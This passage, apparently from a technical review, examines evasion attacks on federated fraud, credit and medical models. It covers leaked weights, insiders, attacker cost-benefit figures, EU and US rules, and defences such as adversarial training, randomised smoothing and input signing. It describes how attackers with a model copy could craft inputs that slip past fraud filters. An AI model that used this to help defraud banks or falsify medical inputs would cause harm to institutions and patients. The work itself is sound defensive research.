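Former members are also a risk. Kairouz and colleagues warn that past participants can collude with future ones to poison a model. A former member can attempt evasion without help from anyone still in the federation, because it has its own copy of the model. A contract can require departing members to delete the weights, but the others can't reliably check that every backup is gone. In Li and colleagues' test, copies from earlier in training were almost as useful to an attacker as the final model. A bank that keeps retraining on new frauds would make an old copy less useful, but a hospital that updates its model once a year would give a former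 member much longer to use it.

One leaked copy exposes every member that uses the same model, and this shared exposure weakens each member's incentive to protect its own copy. Suppose a leak leads to €10 million of fraud, spread evenly over ten banks. The bank that leaked the model loses €1 million, and the other nine together lose €9 million. If each bank considers only its own losses, all ten will spend too little on security.

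The contract could make the responsible bank pay for the whole loss, but the others would first have to identify that bank. With FedAvg, every member receives identical weights, so a leaked file doesn't show which member it came from. Access logs might show this, if each member keeps them and agrees to let someone else inspect them.

The person who benefits from a wrong answer is often a customer or patient, who has signed no agreement with the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues also treat customers as the attackers in their own experiments. A customer only needs to submit an altered input to attack the model. Without the model's weights, though, the customer would probably rely on guesswork and simple tricks, as most known attackers do.

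The two-party attack described earlier, a leak from one member to outside fraudsters, requires two kinds of wrongdoing, so it is less likely than either alone. But it doesn't require any institution to betray its partners, and the contracts mainly address that kind of betrayal.

### Whether attackers would bother with the weights

The finding that real attackers don't compute gradients comes mostly from systems whose weights they couldn't see. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* gives the lack of white-box access to a deployed detector as one reason why gradient attacks are impractical, but a member of an ordinary federation has white-box access to the model.

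An attacker can also use the weights without calculating gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. A phisher with a copy of the model, or a card thief with a copy of a fraud model, could do this in private.

Having a copy of the model saves an attacker less effort than it might seem. In 2021, practitioners ran a competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could see the detectors' scores but not how they worked. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, four teams succeeded with every page. One person needed 608 queries over 12 days. The winning pair used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the competition's 42 days, partly because they waited to see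 how others did. The winners relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work, which a copy of the detectors would not have given them.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend judging an attack by what it costs and what it brings in. Suppose a fraud ring can buy a leaked copy of a bank's model for €50,000, and each successful payment is worth €680. The copy would let the ring get 90% of its payments through. How quickly it pays for itself depends on how well crude tricks already work:

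| Success rate with crude tricks | Extra income per attempt from the copy | Attempts needed to recover €50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | €68 | 736 |
| 30% | €408 | 123 |

These figures are invented and leave out the risk of prison, but they show why past behaviour is an uncertain guide to future attacks. Where simple tricks work, as they often do now, few criminals have a reason to pay for the weights. A bank may have joined the federation to get a better filter, but a filter that stops more of the simple tricks also makes a stolen copy of the weights more valuable.

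### What the rules ask

**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Their security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err.

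The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and specifies no test, leaving the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and hoped to inform the technical standards that will add detail to them.

Article 15 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but that phrase may not cover the members of a federation. A member bank is authorised to hold the weights, though not to use them for fraud, and it is not obviously a third party. The later passage on adversarial examples has no such limit, so a cautious developer would test against members as well as outsiders.

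None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 December 2027. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

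The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A shared credit model would therefore have to meet Article 15, but a shared fraud filter like the one Swift tested probably would not, even though fraudsters have the clearest motive to attack it.

**American medical devices.** In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists model evasion among the cybersecurity threats manufacturers should consider when they apply to market a device. FDA guidance is not binding, but since 2023 US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities. These rules would not normally cover a hospital's internal research model until someone wanted to market it as a device.

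**American banks.** Three US banking regulators replaced their guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI but covers other AI models, so it would apply to a typical fraud or credit model. Its sections on testing, validation and monitoring do not mention adversarial inputs.

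A bank could follow all of that advice and still miss that its model is vulnerable to evasion attacks. The guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, which would reveal an attack only after the bank had lost money. It also recommends considering risks that could affect several models at once, such as shared data or methods, but it refers to the models within one bank, whereas a weakness in a federated model affects several banks at the same time.

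The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### Who answers for a model with many makers

The AI Act gives the duties in Article 15 to the system's provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into use under its own name. If a technology company runs the federation and supplies the finished model under its own brand, the company is the provider and the hospitals are users. If ten hospitals each put the model into use under their own names, each could be a provider and therefore responsible for the robustness of a model trained mostly on data it has never seen.

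Under the Act, a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that personalises the shared model by retraining it on its own patients' data might therefore become its provider, unless the original provider had planned for the change and assessed it in advance.

The answer is simpler under US bank guidance, which makes each bank responsible for managing the risks of the models it uses, including those from outside suppliers who don't reveal their code or data. A bank would therefore still be responsible for a weak fraud filter that the consortium had built.

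A member of an ordinary federation is better placed to test its model than the customer of a supplier that keeps its model secret. The member has the weights, so it can run the same white-box attacks as a dishonest member, without anyone else's records. But it can't easily fix the weaknesses it finds, because retraining the shared model requires the other members. A bank acting alone can only add its own checks, adapt its copy or stop using the model.

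The members therefore need to agree in advance who will test each new version by attacking it before release, how robust it must be and who can withdraw a version that fails. They also need rules for how soon a member must report a leak and how the members will share the losses if nobody can trace it. Huang and colleagues describe contracts that divide a federation's profits according to what each member contributed. Dividing the losses from a stolen model would be harder, because the member responsible may be reluctant to admit it.

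## Whether adversarial training removes the exposure

A consortium that finds its shared model easy to fool can retrain it on adversarial examples. This method, called adversarial training, is the best-tested defence against evasion, and it works in federated learning but leaves much of the exposure in place. Without it, accuracy under a strong attack is close to zero. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 0% accuracy for both central and federated models under 40 steps of PGD. With adversarial training, the best federated model described below correctly classified 36% of CIFAR-10 photographs altered by AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks.

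### One round of federated adversarial training

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, appear to have been the first to combine adversarial training with federated averaging. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, set out a round as follows:

1. The server sends the current global weights to every participant.
2. Each participant takes a batch of its own records and runs PGD against its own copy of the model. This produces an altered version of each record, which keeps its correct label.
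3. The participant adjusts its weights to reduce the error on the altered records. Because the weights have changed, it runs PGD again for the next batch. It continues until it has gone through its data one or more times.
4. It sends its weights to the server, which averages them as usual.

If each participant took a single gradient step per round on all its data, federated adversarial training would match central adversarial training, as with ordinary FedAvg, because the altered version of a record depends only on that record and the current weights. When participants train locally for longer, each one attacks a model that has already moved towards its own data.

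Suppose one bank's local filter has drifted to weights of (1, 0) and another's to (0, -1). Both train on the fraudulent payment (0.6, 0.5) with a budget of 0.1. The attack on the first bank's filter only lowers the amount, giving (0.5, 0.5), and the attack on the second's only raises the history with the payee, giving (0.6, 0.6). The server averages the two filters to (0.5, -0.5). The best attack on the averaged filter makes both changes, giving (0.5, 0.6), a payment that neither bank has trained on.

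### Computing power and passes over the data

Ten steps of PGD add ten gradient calculations to each training step, so each step takes about eleven times as much computing. Adversarial training also needed about 800 rounds to converge in a test by Shah and colleagues with five participants, while ordinary training converged within 300. Together, these figures imply about 29 times as much computing. That is a serious obstacle for phones, but a hospital could probably manage it for a small model.

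More local passes over the data reduce the number of rounds needed, but they also let the participants' models drift apart. When Shah and colleagues used many passes per round, robust accuracy rose quickly and then fell. Their own method, FedDynAT, starts with many passes, gradually reduces them, and penalises drift. It reached 35.9% robust accuracy in 100 rounds, while training with one pass per round took 800 rounds to reach 36%.

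Participants also differ in computing power. Zhang and colleagues report that Zizzo and colleagues let some participants train adversarially while the rest trained normally, and that in pFedDef, better-equipped participants do extra work for the others.

Training on single-step FGSM examples takes less computation but can give much weaker protection. In a central test by Dang and colleagues, a model trained on FGSM examples was only 27% accurate under the same kind of attack, while one trained on PGD examples was 47% accurate under that FGSM attack.

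### What non-IID data do to robustness

Shah and colleagues compared central and federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. In the IID version, all five participants had data with the same distribution. In the non-IID CIFAR-10 version, each held 92% of the images for two of the ten labels and 2% of the images for each of the others. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets:

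| Data and network | Central | Federated, IID | Federated, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 42 (75) | 42 (74.5) | 36 (67) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 44 (75) | 44 (75) | 36 (68.5) |
| EMNIST, small network | 72 (84.5) | 72 (84) | 58 (84) |

Federated training did not reduce robustness when the data were IID, but it reduced robustness by 6 to 14 percentage points when they were non-IID. On EMNIST, robust accuracy fell by 14 points while clean accuracy barely changed, so a consortium that monitored only clean accuracy would not have noticed the drop.

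Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, found evidence that the adversarial examples themselves make the drift worse. The stronger the attack they used in training, the further participants' weights moved from the average. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also peaked and then declined, ending 6 points below the peak when they trained with a budget of 2/255 and 13 points below it with 8/255. A consortium should therefore test the model throughout training and keep the most robust version.

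Zhang and colleagues argue that a participant with few examples of a label learns it poorly, and that adversarial training makes this worse because altered examples are harder to learn. In their account, averaging several such models can then widen the accuracy gap between common and rare labels and give participants inconsistent results. They present part of this explanation as a conjecture, and their per-label measurements come from one randomly chosen participant.

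The experiments had 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 22% with IID data and 9% with non-IID data. The non-IID model seems not to have learned the task at all, because it classified only 15% of unaltered images correctly, and guessing would give 10%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 47% accuracy on unaltered images for the same method with non-IID data, apparently from the same dataset. The 15% probably reflects one very difficult way of dividing the data among participants.

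The researchers' own method gives more weight to images that PGD can push across the decision boundary in a few steps, and keeps each local model's output for an altered image close to the global model's output for the original. It raised clean accuracy on the difficult split to 52% and robust accuracy to 21%. This is a large improvement on a failed model, but the attack still succeeded on most images.

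### Comparisons with central training

Zhu and colleagues report that federated adversarial training did better than central training on IID data. This depends on the attack and the training method. Their own method, SFAT, gives extra weight to the participants with the lowest loss on adversarial examples. With five equally large participants, the one with the lowest loss might count for 26% of the average and the others for 18.5% each. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent:

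| Data | Central | Federated, IID | SFAT, IID | Federated, non-IID | SFAT, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 36.2 | 29.2 | 32.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.4 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| SVHN | 70.9 | 70.1 | 71.3 | 66.5 | 68.6 |

Plain federated training was slightly less robust than central training on all three datasets, even with IID data. SFAT was more robust than central training on two of the datasets with IID data, but on none with non-IID data. Plain federated training did better than central training against FGSM on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but FGSM is a weak attack.

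The central model in this comparison may also have been poor. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues' central model had a clean accuracy of 66%, compared with 75% in the earlier study by Shah and colleagues, which used the same type of network and training budget. A better-trained central model might have erased SFAT's lead of less than 2 points.

SFAT would also create a new risk among participants who don't trust each other. The server relies on each participant to report its own loss, so a dishonest one could gain influence over the model by reporting a very low loss. An honest hospital with unusual patients might have a high loss and lose influence, although in the CIFAR-10 experiment the extra weight moved among all the participants.

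Dang and colleagues found federated training close to central training on some attacks and better on one. They used CIFAR-10 and four attacks. Two of these, C&W and DeepFool, look for the smallest change that fools the model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last two columns, each of ten participants had images with only two labels or only one:

| Attack | Central | 5 participants, IID | 10 participants, IID | Two labels each | One label each |
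|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 80.8 | 66.2 | 57.8 | 11.0 |
| FGSM | 65.4 | 63.1 | 51.5 | 54 | 1.6 |
| C&W | 81 | 81 | 76 | 57 | 11 |
| DeepFool | 83 | 79 | 76 | 62 | 12 |
| PGD | about 72 | 71 | 77 | 59 | 11 |

With ten participants and IID data, the federated model was within 5 points of the central one on C&W and within 7 on DeepFool. It was 5 points ahead on PGD but 14 points behind on FGSM.

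The PGD result is suspect. The model classified 77% of the attacked images correctly but only 66% of the unaltered ones, and an attack should not improve accuracy. The model was also more accurate against PGD than against FGSM, although PGD is normally the stronger attack.

The likely cause is random noise that Dang and colleagues added to the test images as part of the defence. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the attacker's budget of 0.031. It can easily undo the tiny changes that C&W and DeepFool make. An attacker who knew about the noise could look for a change that works across many random samples of it, but the researchers did not test this. Their introduction lists randomisation among the defences that stronger attacks have defeated.

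Sharing data largely restored the non-IID models' accuracy under attack. Giving every participant the same 500 images per label raised accuracy under FGSM from 1.6% to 41% when participants otherwise had one label each, and from 54% to 64% when they had two. But those 5,000 shared images made up more than half of each participant's training data. Hospitals and banks would need public or artificial data that resembled their own, and the experiment did not test such data.

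Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, studied a case closer to medicine. They trained models on electrical recordings of brain activity from the scalp, treating each person as a separate participant. Adversarial training had different effects on two of their datasets. When the model had to tell which of six movements a person was imagining, accuracy under white-box attack rose from 10% to 20%, but clean accuracy fell from 36% to 26%. When it had to detect the brain's response to a target stimulus, accuracy under attack rose from 67% to 73% and clean accuracy rose from 77% to 79%.

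The full SAFE method was more accurate than central adversarial training on both ordinary and altered recordings. But it also adjusts for differences between people's signals and trains against small changes to the model's weights. The central models had neither addition, so the comparison doesn't show that federated training itself made the model more robust.

Most of the disagreement between these studies therefore comes from how they divided the data, how well they trained the central model and how they attacked the models. Federated adversarial training usually comes close to central training when the data are IID and there are only a few participants. It usually falls behind when the data are non-IID, so hospitals with different patients should expect a gap. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained federated model also trailed the centrally trained one after full training, even though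 their data were IID.

### How well the tests match a dishonest member

In all five studies, at least some of the attacks used the trained model's weights. That is the right test for a federation whose members receive the model, since Kim and colleagues' hardened model looked much safer against outsiders than against participants.

Zhu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues tested their models with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the ten-step PGD that Shah and colleagues used for both training and testing. Because Shah and colleagues used no other attack, their robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high. AutoAttack is a good test of a defence that changes only the training, but a defence that also acts at prediction time should be tested with an attack designed to get around it. Examples are Dang and colleagues' noise and the input filter that Xiong and colleagues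 combined with adversarial training.

Even a strong test covers only the kind of alteration it uses. The image experiments mostly limit how much each pixel can change, and Zhu and colleagues note that real attackers may combine pixel changes with other methods, such as slightly distorting an image's shape. Someone seeking a false insurance payment also has no reason to keep changes within the limit used in training.

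None of these studies used data on payments, loan applications or insurance claims. Results on Simonetto and colleagues' credit models were uneven, so a bank can't assume that gains on photographs will carry over to its own model.

### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The proof holds even if the attacker has the weights, which makes it attractive for a federation. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the model's most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ and the next most common has probability $p_B$, no change with a Euclidean length below

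$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the model estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed length is 0.32. That is less than a fifth of the 1.74 total length that a CIFAR-10 attack can reach under the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the image harder to recognise. Each prediction also requires many runs of the model. Adding noise to payment data would create impossible records.

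Researchers have applied these methods to federated learning. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues that combines randomised smoothing with federated adversarial training, and Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Alfarra and colleagues on certified robustness in federated learning. None of the comparisons above includes a certified model, so a hospital or bank cannot use them to judge how much accuracy it would lose by adopting one.

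### Keeping the weights from members

A consortium could run the finished model on one protected server and let members submit inputs to it. This would prevent members from running PGD on the final weights and leave fewer copies to steal. But members would still have a recent copy from training, which can be almost as useful to an attacker, so the consortium would also have to protect the weights during training, for example in secure enclaves.

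Members could still attack through queries. Zhang and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models with both AutoAttack and Square, an attack that uses only the model's outputs. With standard adversarial training and non-IID data, accuracy was as follows:

| Data | No attack | Square (queries only) | AutoAttack (has the weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 39% | 23% | 14% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 26% | 14% | 10% |
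| ImageNet-12 | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Withholding the weights would therefore have saved between 3 and 9 percentage points. AutoAttack should always do at least as much damage as Square, because Square is one of its four attacks. Withholding the weights could help more if the server also limited queries or returned only labels, because Square relies on scores.

Secrecy adds little without adversarial training, because a surrogate was usually enough to fool Kim and colleagues' undefended models.

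The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Members would have to send patient scans or payment details to the server for every prediction, even though they used federated learning to avoid sending them for training. Encryption can hide the inputs from the server, but it slows predictions, which is a problem for card payments. A server failure would also affect every member at once.

### Checking where inputs come from

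A digital signature added by the scanner would reveal any later change to an image, as would the stored hash that Finlayson and colleagues recommend. The hospital or insurer has to check the signature immediately before the model processes the image. Older scanners may need new hardware or software, and a hospital would need a procedure for patients who arrive with unsigned images.

Signatures don't help when the attacker creates the input, such as when a dermatologist selects among genuine photographs or a fraudster sets the amount of a payment. A bank can limit the fraudster's choices by calculating as many fields as possible, such as account age, from its own records instead of accepting them from the customer. This is harder in vertical federation, where the bank can't see its partner's fields.

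Another kind of check looks for statistical signs of tampering in the input. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger attacks defeated such detectors and filters meant to remove the tampering. The prediction-time defences that Fime and colleagues tested on medical images also gave little reliable protection. Checking where an input came from doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it is the better choice where the equipment allows it, though none of the federated experiments described here measured how many attacks it would stop.

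### Human review

Reviewers can catch an attack if they have time to consult information that the attacker didn't alter, such as a patient's history or a loan applicant's payslip. They rarely have time to do this for card payments.

Institutions often have people review only the cases that a model scores close to its threshold, and an attacker with the weights can plan for this. Suppose the three banks review every payment that scores between -0.2 and 0 on their filter. The fraudulent payment (0.6, 0.5) needed a budget of just over 0.05 to pass, and now needs just over 0.11 to pass without review. The rule makes the fraudster's task harder, but the payments that get through unreviewed are the ones the model scores as safest.

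Random checks are harder to plan for. If a bank reviews 1% of accepted payments at random, a fraudster who sends 100 altered ones has a 63% chance of having at least one reviewed. If reviewers recognise only half of the frauds they see, the chance that they catch at least one is 39%. A bank that accepts a million payments a day would need to review 10,000 of them daily, so it would probably have to concentrate on large payments or new payees.

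People also make mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues' specialists did with altered mammograms, and a reviewer who sees the model's answer first may be inclined to agree with it. None of the studies above tested how much protection reviewers provide when they see a federated model's answers along with altered scans or payments during ordinary work.
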